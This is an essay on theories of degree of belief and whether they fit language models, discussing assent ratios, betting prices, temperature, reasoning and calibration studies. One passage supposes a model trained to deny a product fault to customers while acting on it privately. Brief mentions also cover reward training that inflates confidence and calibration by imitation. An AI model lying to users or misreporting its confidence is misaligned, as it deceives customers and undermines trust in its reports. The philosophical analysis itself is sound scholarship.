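# Philosophical theories of degree of belief and whether they fit language models

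## What a degree of belief is, and which numbers a language model produces

A degree of belief, or credence, is how strongly someone holds a proposition to be true, usually given as a number from 0 to 1. A proposition is what a sentence says, so "it will be sunny tomorrow" and "tomorrow will be a sunny day" express the same one. In an example from Huber (2009), Sophia's degree of belief that it will be sunny in Vienna tomorrow might be .52, and her degree of belief that the train will leave on time might be .23. She is therefore more confident about the weather than about the train. Any further meaning of the numbers depends, as Huber notes, on the underlying theory of degrees of belief, and philosophers have proposed several. On some theories, a credence is a betting price or a quantity derived from a person's preferences. On others, it is part of the best interpretation of the person's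 behaviour, or an internal state that has causal effects. Some philosophers think that nobody can define it in other terms.

The question now also arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers who test these models often report how confident a model is in its answer as well as whether the answer is right. A single model produces several numbers that could count as its confidence, and they often differ.

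### Credence, belief, chance and hearsay

Sophia also believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria, with no number attached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* uses this example to illustrate qualitative belief, which it distinguishes from quantitative belief. A person can have a degree of belief in something without believing it. Few people would say that Sophia believes it will be sunny when her degree of belief is only .52. How the two forms of belief are related is a separate problem.

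A credence is also different from a belief about an objective chance. Suppose Sophia knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but has no idea which. She is certain that the chance of heads on the next toss is either 1 or 0. Her credence in heads is still one half, even though she is sure that the chance is not one half.

A credence is also different from a forecast that someone repeats. If Sophia reads out from the newspaper that there is a 70 per cent probability of sun, the figure is the forecaster's. She may adopt it, or she may distrust the newspaper and keep her own credence of .52. This distinction matters more for language models than for people, because the models learn from an enormous body of text in which people state their estimates.

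Probability theory places three constraints on numbers of this kind, the probability axioms. No proposition gets a number below 0. A proposition that is bound to be true, such as "it will be sunny or it will not", gets 1. And where two propositions cannot both be true, the number for "one or the other" is the sum of their separate numbers:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), if A and B exclude each other.

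If Sophia's credence in sun is .52, her credence in no sun must be .48. Her credence that there will be both sun and a punctual train cannot exceed .23, her credence in a punctual train, because whenever both happen the train is punctual. The product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), gives the exact figure. If she thinks the weather makes no difference to the trains, her credence in both must be .52 × .23, or about .12.

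Probabilism is the thesis that a rational agent's credences obey these axioms. It is a claim about how credences ought to be, so a probabilist would call someone with credences of .52 in sun and .60 in no sun irrational rather than treat her as a counterexample.

### How a model turns text into probabilities

A language model is a function from text to a probability distribution. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the steps. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and maps each token to a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises each list in the light of the other tokens, so that the numbers for "bank" come out differently beside "river" and beside "loan". From the last layer the program computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A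 formula known as softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(x(k)/T) / Σ exp(x(i)/T)

Here x(k) is the logit of token k, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the "temperature", which the user can set. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, "Yes" with a logit of 2 and "No" with a logit of 1, the same model would give "Yes" a probability of .73 at a temperature of 1, .88 at 0.5 and .62 at 2. To write a reply, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

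The logits come from training. In pre-training, an algorithm goes through a vast corpus and adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to make each actual next token a little more probable. A pre-trained model therefore estimates how text of a given sort continues. Its estimates bear on truth only indirectly. After "Who directed Fight Club? David", the token "Fincher" is probable because people who write about the film mostly get its director right.

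Post-training then turns this text-completer into an assistant. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the usual process, in which developers train the model further on sample prompts and responses, then adjust it towards responses that human judges rank highly. The model still produces a distribution over next tokens, but the distribution now reflects what earned approval or reward rather than estimating how existing text would continue.

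Post-training can harm calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and its results. Of the answers to which a calibrated model gives a probability of .8, about 80 per cent are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that pre-trained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training makes their calibration worse even where accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that suggests a likely mechanism, which is that the reward models used in place of human judges during training often give higher scores to confident responses, right or wrong. According to *RL-ARC* (2026), training that rewards correct final answers also tends to reinforce overconfident reasoning, because the reward takes no account of confidence. All three works are reporting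 earlier findings here, though those findings agree.

We can't conclude that a model has no opinions about film directors just because it predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It confuses the objective used to train a system with a full description of what the system does, and it also leaves out post-training. Rejecting the inference still leaves open whether models have credences.

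### Four candidates

The most direct candidate for a model's degree of belief is the answer probability, the probability that the model gives to a particular answer as the continuation of a question. If the prompt is "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or false?" and the token "True" gets .75, one might read this as a credence of .75, though the inference from probability to credence needs its own defence. When the answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) points out that the probability of the answer token is then conditional on that reasoning.

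Sampling frequency is the share of repeated runs in which the model gives a certain answer. Keeling and Street imagine a model that names Fincher in 40 of 100 runs, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25. A researcher might infer from this that the model's confidence in Fincher is about .4. For a one-token answer without prior reasoning, the sampling frequency approaches the answer probability as the number of runs grows, if the researcher keeps the same temperature and samples from the full distribution.

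Stated confidence is what a model reports when someone asks how sure it is, such as "75%" or "fairly confident". The report is sampled text, so a second run may produce a different one. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts two accounts of where stated confidence comes from. In the first, it is a readout of the token probabilities used to select the answer. In the second, the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

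The last candidate is a value read from internal activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute on the way to an output. Researchers usually obtain it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes beat stated confidence in all three domains it tested, and nearly halved the calibration error in factual recall and logical reasoning. But what a probe estimates depends on the labels its makers chose. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained theirs to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree in meaning, not whether an answer was correct. In 9 of their 11 tests on factual questions, a simple classifier given only the words of the question matched or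 beat the probe at the earliest layer where the probe was informative. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting what kind of question was asked.

All four numbers can differ on a single question without any malfunction. Suppose we ask a model whether 1,003, which is 17 × 59, is prime. If it has to answer immediately, it might give "No" a probability of .45. If it can reason first, it might find the factors and answer "No" in 70 runs out of 100, a sampling frequency of .70. In each of those 70 runs, the answer token might have a probability of .99, because the reasoning before it has nearly settled the answer. The model might also state a confidence of 95 per cent, and a probe on its activations might return .60. These figures are invented, but the mechanism permits all of them, and "the model's confidence that 1,003 is not prime" could refer to any of them.

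Measurements on real models show equally wide gaps. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and varied only the text before each answer. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. The average score was .149 after the bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Rescaling the scores cannot correct for this, because the order of the answers also changed. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones much better after the original prompt.

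Stated confidence also has problems as a measure of belief. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small models to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They also let the models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing when the probability of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed in 26.8 per cent of the cases where they stated 90 or more. In a third format, the models picked one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers gave each label a fixed probability. Across questions, those probabilities barely correlated with the probe's readings (.086).

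*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked such numbers through a conversation. In one model with 7 billion parameters, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even where accuracy stayed level, while the probability of the answer's wording often rose on the same turns. Tran also trained a probe to recognise correct first answers and then left it unchanged. Its score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the correct one, though on four of the six models this pattern did not hold for questions not used to train it. Tran concludes that measures which respond to different interventions cannot both estimate one underlying confidence. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a frightened person's pulse and words also respond to different things, yet both are imperfect evidence of fear. The result does show that the measures are not interchangeable, although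 they are commonly treated that way.

Most of this evidence comes from small models, and the results for stronger ones are better in some respects. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 500 cases per domain and asked about each case in 16 ways, some requesting a probability and others a decision. For the most capable models, one inferred number per case predicted most of the replies well, and stated probabilities were a fairly good guide to that number. Weaker models did much worse. All 16 outputs were written replies, so the study doesn't show whether token probabilities and activations would also be consistent with the inferred number.

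### What it is, how to measure it, what reason demands

To decide which of these numbers, if any, is the model's credence, we have to separate three questions: what a credence is, how an observer can find out what someone's credence is, and what rationality requires of credences. In 2007 the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek complained that their colleagues rush past the first question to get to the third. They observed that an argument for probabilism has two stages, an account of what degrees of belief are and a proof that those things should obey the probability axioms. Most of the literature concerns the proof, but the proof is irrelevant to probabilism if the things it describes are not degrees of belief.

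The same complaint applies to work on language models. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) define a model's credence as a probability that obeys the axioms by construction. They distinguish it from the distribution of the model's sampled answers, whose randomness comes from the sampling procedure and need not express uncertainty about the world. To infer the credence from the answers, they explicitly assume that the two coincide, an assumption they say other researchers usually make tacitly. They then test whether measured confidences satisfy the axioms. For example, a model's confidences in rival answers should add up to 1, and its confidence in a two-step answer should not exceed its confidence in the second step given the first.

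When a model's numbers violate the axioms, Matta and colleagues recognise that the fault may lie in the model's beliefs or in the instrument used to measure them. They propose to tell these apart by checking whether the instrument gives the same reading when the wording changes. If it does and the numbers still violate the axioms, they attribute the violation to the beliefs. But stability under rewording is weak evidence that an instrument measures belief. An instrument that returned .9 for everything would be perfectly stable and would violate the axioms, yet its readings would provide no information about what the model believes. To trust an instrument as a measure of credence, one needs some idea of what credence is, and the axioms do not provide it.

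### Whether researchers mean it literally

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who describe a language model's confidence are generally talking about credence. On this reading, someone who writes that a model is 75 per cent confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club* is describing, truly or falsely, the model's degree of belief. Keeling and Street find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have degrees of belief at all. But the researchers' sentences look like descriptions of credences, and researchers support them with measurements, as people do when they think there is a fact to discover. This gives some reason to take the sentences literally, and Keeling and Street strengthen the case by rejecting the two most obvious alternatives.

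Another view is that talk of confidence is shorthand for next-token probabilities. Keeling and Street answer that this would fit claims about which token follows which, but researchers attribute to models confidence in many other kinds of propositions. This answer is weak, because a remark about one thing can be shorthand for a measurement of it. A driver who says her car thinks the tank is empty is talking about the tank, but she means only that the gauge reads zero. A better reason to reject the shorthand view is that researchers also apply the word "confidence" to stated percentages and sampling frequencies, and they argue over which of these signals measures confidence best. They would have nothing to argue over if the word were only shorthand for token probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues report that the literature often treats the different signals as estimators of one "unified epistemic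 state".

The other alternative, which is harder to dismiss, is that engineers only want a well-calibrated number attached to each answer, so that users know how far to rely on it, and don't care whether the number reflects any credence. Keeling and Street respond by citing the researchers' stated aim of honesty. Amanda Askell and colleagues want a model to be honest about its internal state as well as accurate about the world. Stephanie Lin and colleagues warn that "a model could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual", and count this as a kind of dishonesty. An imitator would satisfy them if they wanted only calibration, so on this argument their objection shows that they believe there is a real confidence which the imitator fails to report.

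The argument shows only that objecting to the imitator requires some fact about the model that its report can match or miss. That fact need not be a credence. A model might state 70 per cent confidence on a class of hard questions, because a cautious expert would, yet give its chosen answer in only 20 runs out of 100. A researcher could call the report unfaithful because it doesn't match the sampling frequency, without taking any view about degrees of belief. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, whom Keeling and Street also quote, write that they would "eventually" like to train honest systems, but that aim for later systems does not settle what "confidence" means in a table of results for present ones.

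Some researchers have also become more cautious in their usage since 2024. Kim and Kang define a confidence score as a number that expresses how likely an answer is to be correct, without using mental terms. Tran explicitly makes no psychological claim about the probe's readings, and Matta and colleagues call credence a "normative reference object", without assuming that a model's actual state fits it. Smolin and Wilder ask whether a model acts as if it held beliefs, and judge the attribution by how well it predicts. Keeling and Street consider a related reading, on which credences are formal constructs derived from an agent's choices. They set it aside partly because it would require evidence of consistent choices, while researchers were offering stated percentages and answer frequencies. This reason has less force against Smolin and Wilder, whose evidence includes decisions. By contrast,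 *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) attributes credences to models without qualification when it discusses whether they can report "their credence" in a claim. These few papers may not be representative, and Keeling and Street allowed for exceptions. But the exceptions now include some of the most careful work on measurement, so the meaning of "confidence" has to be determined for each paper. The literal reading is most secure for researchers who want honest models and mean by honesty that a model reports what it really believes. They cannot base their case on calibration, since the imitator is calibrated too.

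## Credence as the probability of saying yes

Anyone who means literally that a model is 80 per cent confident needs a bridge principle, a rule that matches outputs to credences. The difficulty is that credences are assigned to propositions, while a model assigns probabilities to tokens, so a probability of .60 for the token "Yes" looks like an estimate about a word. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues propose a rule called the Minimal Assent Connection. We ask the model whether a proposition p is true, and we treat its tendency to assent as the strength of its belief in p. The rule uses only the model's own next-token probabilities, and it applies to any proposition we can phrase as a question.

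### From "Yes" to a ratio

Suppose we ask a model "Is it the case that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and it gives "Yes" a probability of .60. Other affirmations, such as "Sure" and "Indeed", get .12 between them. "No" gets .15, other denials get .03, and the remaining .10 goes to everything else. (The figures are invented.) The simplest rule equates the credence with the probability of "Yes":

cr(p) = P("Yes" | "Is it the case that p?")

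This rule gives a credence of .60. Keeling and Street call it the simple bridge principle and reject it for the same reason Hofweber and colleagues do. "Sure" affirms the proposition just as "Yes" does, so the rule leaves out .12 of the probability the model gives to affirmative answers and sets the credence too low.

One repair would be to make the model answer "yes" or "no", either by instruction or by blocking every other token. Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to, because this alters the model or the prompt, and they want a rule that applies to any model as it stands. They add up the probabilities of all affirmative replies instead, including those of several tokens, such as "I couldn't agree more":

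as(p) = Σ P(s | "Is it the case that p?"), summed over all assenting replies s

The sum is .72. Using this sum as the credence is, for single tokens, what Keeling and Street call the additive bridge principle. It still sets the credence too low, because .10 of the probability went elsewhere. Some of that may have gone to refusals ("As an AI language model, I cannot...") and some to irrelevant words, such as Keeling and Street's examples "triangle" and "Basingstoke". If a developer trained the model to decline half of all questions about living people, the additive rule would roughly halve its credences about them, even if nothing else in the model had changed.

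The last step therefore compares assent only with dissent. If ds(p) is the summed probability of all denials, then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

In the example, this is .72 / (.72 + .18), or .80. Keeling and Street call it the normalised bridge principle. Nobody can list every way of agreeing, so Hofweber and colleagues suggest the Yes-No approximation, which counts only "Yes" and "No". Here it gives .60 / .75, which is also .80, but only because the synonyms happen to divide in the same proportion as "Yes" and "No". Its accuracy for a real model has to be tested empirically.

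A drawback of normalising is that the credence can rest on very little of the model's probability. If a model declines to answer with probability .999, and says "Yes" with probability .0008 and "No" with probability .0002, its credence is still .80. The normalised probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to a single question always add up to 1, but the credence in not-p comes from a separate question, so the credences in p and not-p need not add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues leave this open deliberately, as they regard adding up to 1 as a demand of rationality rather than part of what a credence is.

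### Hedged answers and reworded questions

Keeling and Street object that, besides affirmations, denials and irrelevant words, a model can reply "probably", "unlikely", "perhaps" or "unsure", each of which expresses an attitude to the proposition. The normalised rule ignores "triangle" because the word expresses no such attitude, but that reason does not apply to "probably". Suppose a model gives "Probably" a probability of .90, "Yes" .02 and "No" .08. The formula returns a credence of .20, even though nearly all the model's replies would lean towards the proposition.

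Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged replies because they want to be able to ask whether a model hedges appropriately, saying "I am certain" only when its credence is high. If hedged replies helped to determine the credence, the comparison would be partly circular. They suggest that "I am quite sure that p" has two parts, an assertion of p and a comment on the speaker's own state, and that only the assertion should count as assent. This works for "quite sure" but not for "probably", which contains no outright assertion of p to separate from the comment. Their reason for excluding hedged replies is good, but .20 is still an implausible credence for the model that nearly always says "Probably".

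One could include hedged answers by giving each hedge a weight, say .75 for "probably". Keeling and Street doubt that this would work, because it involves two scales: the probability of a word and the degree of confidence that the word expresses. They see no obvious way to combine a 70 per cent probability of "Yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably". A weighted average would also assign the same credence, .75, to a model that always answers "probably" and one that answers "yes" in three runs out of four and "no" in the fourth, although the first looks moderately confident and the second looks unstable.

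Their other objection is that the probability of "Yes" depends on how the question is worded. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" mean the same thing, but models can and do give different probabilities to "Yes" after each. Hofweber and colleagues can partly answer this, since their formula always uses the wording "Is it the case that p?". But p still has to be written as a sentence, and different sentences can express the same proposition, such as "Fincher directed Fight Club" and "Fight Club was directed by Fincher". If the probability of "Yes" is .80 with one sentence and .70 with the other, the formula assigns two credences to one proposition.

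An obvious remedy is to average over many wordings. Keeling and Street mention something similar, but they want an independent reason to think that the result would track a credence. We would also have to decide which wordings to include and how much weight to give each, and the formula doesn't specify either. None of this matters much when the wordings yield nearly the same probability, but when the probabilities vary widely, the average may hide the fact that the model has no settled opinion.

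### Temperature and sampling

The probabilities in the formula also depend on the temperature T, which the user sets. As Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, changing it amounts to raising each probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

p_T(k) = p(k)^(1/T) / Σ p(i)^(1/T)

Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only tokens, with probabilities of .80 and .20 at temperature 1, or odds of 4 to 1. At temperature 2 the odds become the square root of that, 2 to 1, and the probability of "Yes" falls to about .67. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, and the probability rises to about .94. Keeling and Street argue that if a model has credences, they must be encoded in its weights. Changing the temperature does not change the weights, so at most one of these three probabilities can be the model's credence.

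They also offer a reply on behalf of the method, which is that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is not arbitrary. The training algorithm scored the model's predictions at that temperature and adjusted the weights accordingly, so the model learned the probabilities at that temperature, and other settings distort them.

The formula itself gives a further reason to favour temperature 1. In the example with .72 for assent and .18 for dissent, suppose that the .12 for other affirmations belongs entirely to "Sure" and the .03 for other denials to "Never". At temperature 2 the ratio falls from .80 to about .67. If the same .12 is instead spread evenly over four words, the ratio at temperature 2 is about .72, because a high temperature increases the share of improbable tokens and there are now more of them. Temperature 1 is the only setting at which the number of synonyms sharing the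 assent makes no difference. Longer replies give another reason to favour it. Programs apply the temperature to one token at a time. At temperature 1 this gives the same results as applying it to whole replies, but Mattei and Loureiro note that the results generally differ at other temperatures. In a toy model with two-token replies, they show that raising the temperature can even make the replies less varied overall.

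So temperature 1 is privileged only as a record of what the model learned, which depends on its training. There is good evidence that the probabilities pre-trained models learn are informative. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and pooled those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". This extends the additive rule to open questions. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the pre-trained models that answered directly were well calibrated. The proposed explanation is that correcting miscalibration improves prediction, and training tends to find improvements that are easy to learn. For example, a model that put 70 per cent on answers that were right only 60 per cent of the time could predict text better by lowering that figure.

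Post-training can make a model's probability of saying "yes" differ from its credence. Suppose a model's credence in p is .80, and training awards one point for a correct answer. A model that says "yes" in 80 per cent of runs earns .8 × .8 + .2 × .2, or .68 points on average. A model that always says "yes" earns .80. The reward therefore pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1 whenever the credence is above one half, without changing the credence. Similarly, if we ask a person with a credence of .80 the same question ten times, she doesn't say "no" twice.

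Measurements are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared pre-trained and post-trained versions of models from five providers on multiple-choice questions. Many of the post-trained models put nearly all their probability on a single option, whatever the question, though Mistral's were an exception. The study is observational, so it can't show which stage of training was responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The pre-trained version and a version trained further on sample replies were fairly well calibrated, but a version then trained on preferences between pairs of replies was much worse calibrated.

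Hofweber and colleagues think that pre-trained models generally have no beliefs, because nothing in their training makes truth the standard for their internal states, and that post-trained models may have them. This is awkward for the Minimal Assent Connection, because the case for reading credences from probabilities at temperature 1 is strongest for pre-trained models, which on this view generally have no credences.

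Some engineers instead choose the temperature that makes the model's probabilities best fit the results on questions with known answers. This can improve forecasts, but it is a poor way to find a credence. If we corrected an overconfident friend's estimates this way, the corrected figures would be our estimates, not hers. Mattei and Loureiro also show that if the model gets every test question right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which would give its leading answer to every question a probability of 1.

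The sampling method can also distort the results when a researcher estimates the probabilities from repeated answers. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. In the example, "Yes" alone has a probability of .60, so with p set at .5 the model would answer "Yes" in every run. Keeling and Street recommend setting p to 1, which removes the distortion by keeping every token in the draw. They add that removing it gives no positive reason to think the sampling frequencies reveal a credence.

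### When the model reasons first

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of "Yes" depends on what it happened to write. If r is the reasoning in a given run, the probability of assent given the question alone is an average over all the reasoning that the model might have produced:

P(yes | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(yes | question, r)

In the earlier example, a model has to say whether 1,003 is prime. If it answers at once, it gives "Yes" a probability of .55. If it reasons first, it finds the factors in 70 runs out of 100 and then gives "Yes" .01. We now also assume that it gives "Yes" .99 in the 30 runs where it misses them. If "No" is the only alternative, the model's credence that 1,003 is prime could be .55, .01, .99, or the average after reasoning, which is .7 × .01 + .3 × .99, or about .30.

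Hofweber and colleagues condition on the question alone, which excludes .01 and .99, but their formula doesn't decide between .55 and .30. Their examples of assent are short phrases, and a model that reasons first almost never begins with one, so the ratio would depend on a very small share of the probability. If we force an immediate answer, we get .55, but that is the kind of interference they wanted to avoid. If we count a whole page of reasoning that ends in "yes" as one long assent, we get .30.

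Engineers now distinguish these quantities explicitly. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) separates uncertainty about a question before any reasoning from uncertainty after a particular piece of reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) makes the same distinction for stated confidence. It trains the estimate made before reasoning to predict how likely the model is to solve the problem, and the estimate made afterwards to predict whether the model's answer is right. By contrast, *Learning When to Sample* (2026) computes the probability of each answer option after every sentence of reasoning and calls these probabilities the model's "evolving beliefs".

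A credence can reasonably change during reasoning. Someone who divides 1,003 by 17 becomes sure that it is not prime or, after an arithmetic slip, may become sure that it is. But the probability after reasoning would be suspect if it rose merely because the answer had already been written out. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Reasoning*, using models that answer questions about images. On a set of mathematical problems with pictures, reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 63.6 to 70.4 per cent. Yet the probabilities of its answers tended to rise whether the answers were right or wrong, and they became a worse guide to which answers were right. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones and 0 is a random ranking, their score fell from .432 to .219.

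To find out why, Welch and colleagues took answers to questions about photographs, blanked out every mention of the final answer in the reasoning, and recomputed the probability of that answer. The ranking score rose from .141 to .475, close to the model's .498 without reasoning. Blanking out an equal number of random tokens raised it only to .210. Much of the added confidence therefore seems to come from the answer having already appeared in the text. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of repetition from that of conviction, because the blanked words include the argument's conclusion as well as incidental mentions of it. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a probability of .99 after reasoning as near-certainty about the world.

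Welch and colleagues also tested a version of the Yes-No approximation. After the model had answered, they asked "Is the above answer correct?" and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Reasoning did not raise this measure indiscriminately, but the measure's quality varied. On the mathematical problems, its ranking score was .473 without reasoning, .557 when a prompt asked the model to reason, and .291 in a sister model trained to reason. Agreement among ten sampled answers scored .345, .684 and .767 respectively, which was higher in both reasoning conditions. On a test of recognising cat and dog breeds, however, agreement did worse with reasoning than without it.

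These results concern models that process images, and results for text models vary. Müller and colleagues found that in two families of reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral, the answer probabilities collapsed onto one option. In two others, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the reasoning compared several options and the probabilities stayed spread out. They also tested four measures of confidence on long answers, including the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked to judge its own answer. Only the agreement among sampled final answers was well calibrated.

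That finding supports using the average, .30 in the example, rather than the figure from any single run. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that sampled answers to mathematical problems were often badly calibrated when the models reasoned first. On school problems, the pre-trained models' most frequent answer was almost always right, even though only a weak plurality of runs produced it. The two studies used different models and counted agreement differently, so they don't directly conflict.

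Nakkiran and colleagues also looked at whether a model has information about the average before it starts to reason. They trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted poorly, the model also tended to be poorly calibrated. For hard mathematical problems, they conclude that a model usually can't predict its answer until it has finished reasoning. In such cases .30 accurately describes what the model would do over many runs, but it may not correspond to any estimate the model has before it starts. Whether it can still be the model's credence depends on whether a credence has to be a state present at a particular time or can be a pattern in behaviour.

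### A definition or a measurement

Hofweber and colleagues present their formula as a way to "define" credence for language models. They also write that lists of assenting and dissenting replies will "approximate the target credences", which sounds more like measurement. These claims are consistent if the target is the ratio that a complete list would give. In that case, the formula could never give the wrong credence when applied to a complete list.

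Their treatment of lying makes it hard to maintain that credence is the assent ratio by definition. They say that the account covers only "revealed belief", the belief shown in answers to questions, and that it will not work for models that have learned to lie. They use "lie" to mean an assertion that goes against what the model believes, not just a false one. Suppose a company rewards its model for denying that a product has a fault, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of .02 when customers ask whether the fault exists. When engineers ask the same model for repair instructions, it consistently works around the fault. The formula sets the model's credence in the fault at .02, but the repair instructions suggest a much higher one. If credence were simply the assent ratio, the denials would not go against what the model believes, so they could not be lies. A model that can lie in this way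 must therefore have a credence distinct from its tendency to assent.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, but reply that it is unclear what lying would be for a language model, because it is unclear what a model's belief would be apart from revealed belief. That describes the problem fairly but doesn't fix the definition. To restrict the formula to models that don't lie, we need to know which models those are, and that requires a notion of belief that doesn't come from the formula.

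Hofweber and colleagues also say that the closer a credence is to 1, the harder it should be to give the belief up in the face of new evidence or a conflict with weaker beliefs. The ratio doesn't guarantee this. A model might give "Yes" .95 on one question and .70 on another, then abandon the first answer after one contrary document and keep the second after ten. That result would be evidence that the ratio had ranked the two beliefs wrongly if the ratio is a measurement of credence, but not if it is the definition, because then the model would simply have a strong belief that it gives up easily. Since Hofweber and colleagues treat resistance to revision as part of what a credence is, the ratio makes better sense as a measurement, and experiments like this could test how accurate it is.

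## Credence as a betting price

On the usual reading of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a person's credence, or degree of belief, in a proposition is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. This definition doesn't depend on what anyone says. He took the approach from physics, where Ernst Mach, Albert Einstein and Percy Bridgman had tied concepts such as simultaneity to the operations that measure them.

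Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if it rains in Vienna tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. Clara would buy the ticket at any price up to 70 cents. She would also issue such a ticket to someone else at any price from 70 cents upwards. At exactly 70 cents she would take either side, so that is her fair price, and her credence in rain is .7. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, state the general rule. If C is the price of a fair bet on A and S is the prize, then

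cr(A) = C / S

provided that the ratio is the same for every fair bet on A. Clara's fair price for a ten-dollar ticket must therefore be seven dollars. Both sides of the bet matter, because a purchase at 60 cents would show only that her credence is at least .6.

Hardly anyone bets on the weather, so the definition is more plausible if it refers to bets a person is disposed to make than to bets she actually makes. The definition is also used in the Dutch book argument, according to which a bookie can make a guaranteed profit from anyone whose prices violate the probability axioms.

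### Prices as thermometer readings

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey held a weaker view, on which betting prices measure credences but are not the same thing. Rabinowicz and Eriksson compare them to thermometers, which are reliable only within a certain range of temperatures. A person whose betting price differs from her credence is a counterexample to the definition, but on Jeffrey's view she shows only that betting prices have limits as a measure.

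De Finetti may have been closer to Jeffrey than his reputation suggests. Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* points out that de Finetti used "operational definition" to mean "a definition based on a criterion which allows us to measure it". De Finetti also described a person's opinions as not directly observable, and he worried that people might not care enough about their bets or might hide their opinions from a bookie. Berkovitz notes that these worries make no sense if the price is the opinion. This is good evidence about de Finetti's view, but the stricter definition, which equates price and opinion, needs a separate assessment.

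### Loyalty, scruples and the value of money

Suppose the owner of a football team thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of winning on Saturday. Out of loyalty, she would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it wins, and she wouldn't sell one for less. Her fair price is 60 cents, so defining credence as a betting price seems to give her a credence of .6 when it is really .3.

A defender can reply that the definition requires the ratio of price to prize to be the same for every prize. If backing her own team is worth an extra 30 cents to the owner however large the prize, her fair price for a hundred-dollar ticket is $30.30, a ratio of .303, and the ratio is higher for smaller prizes. The definition then implies that she has no credence rather than the wrong one, which is hardly better, since she plainly has an opinion about Saturday. We could increase the prize until loyalty hardly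 affects the ratio and then read off .3, but this assumes she already has a credence that loyalty was obscuring. Jeffrey can assume that, but it isn't open to someone who defines credence as the price.

A puritan who thinks gambling is a sin has no betting prices, yet she may be nearly sure that it will rain. A defender of the betting account might appeal to the bets she would make if she had no scruples. But losing her religion might change many of her other opinions, so the defender would have to stipulate that her credence in rain stayed the same, which presupposes that she has one. On Jeffrey's view, betting merely fails to measure her credence. We can still learn something about it from whether she takes an umbrella, which suggests that bets are only one of many kinds of choice that reveal credences.

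Even people who are happy to bet may have no single price that they consider fair. Suppose Clara has only $100 and values money logarithmically, so that each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her. Her credence in rain is .7. She would pay at most about $57 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, because losing would leave her with only $43. She would issue such a ticket for no less than about $78. There is therefore no price at which she would take either side of the bet. For a one-dollar ticket, she would pay up to 69.9 cents and accept no less than 70.1 cents, so small prizes almost remove the problem, but they also give her little reason to think carefully.

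Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who developed a theory of degrees of belief in 1926, called betting a "fundamentally sound" way to measure belief. He also considered it inexact, because extra money matters less to the rich and because some people enjoy or dislike betting.

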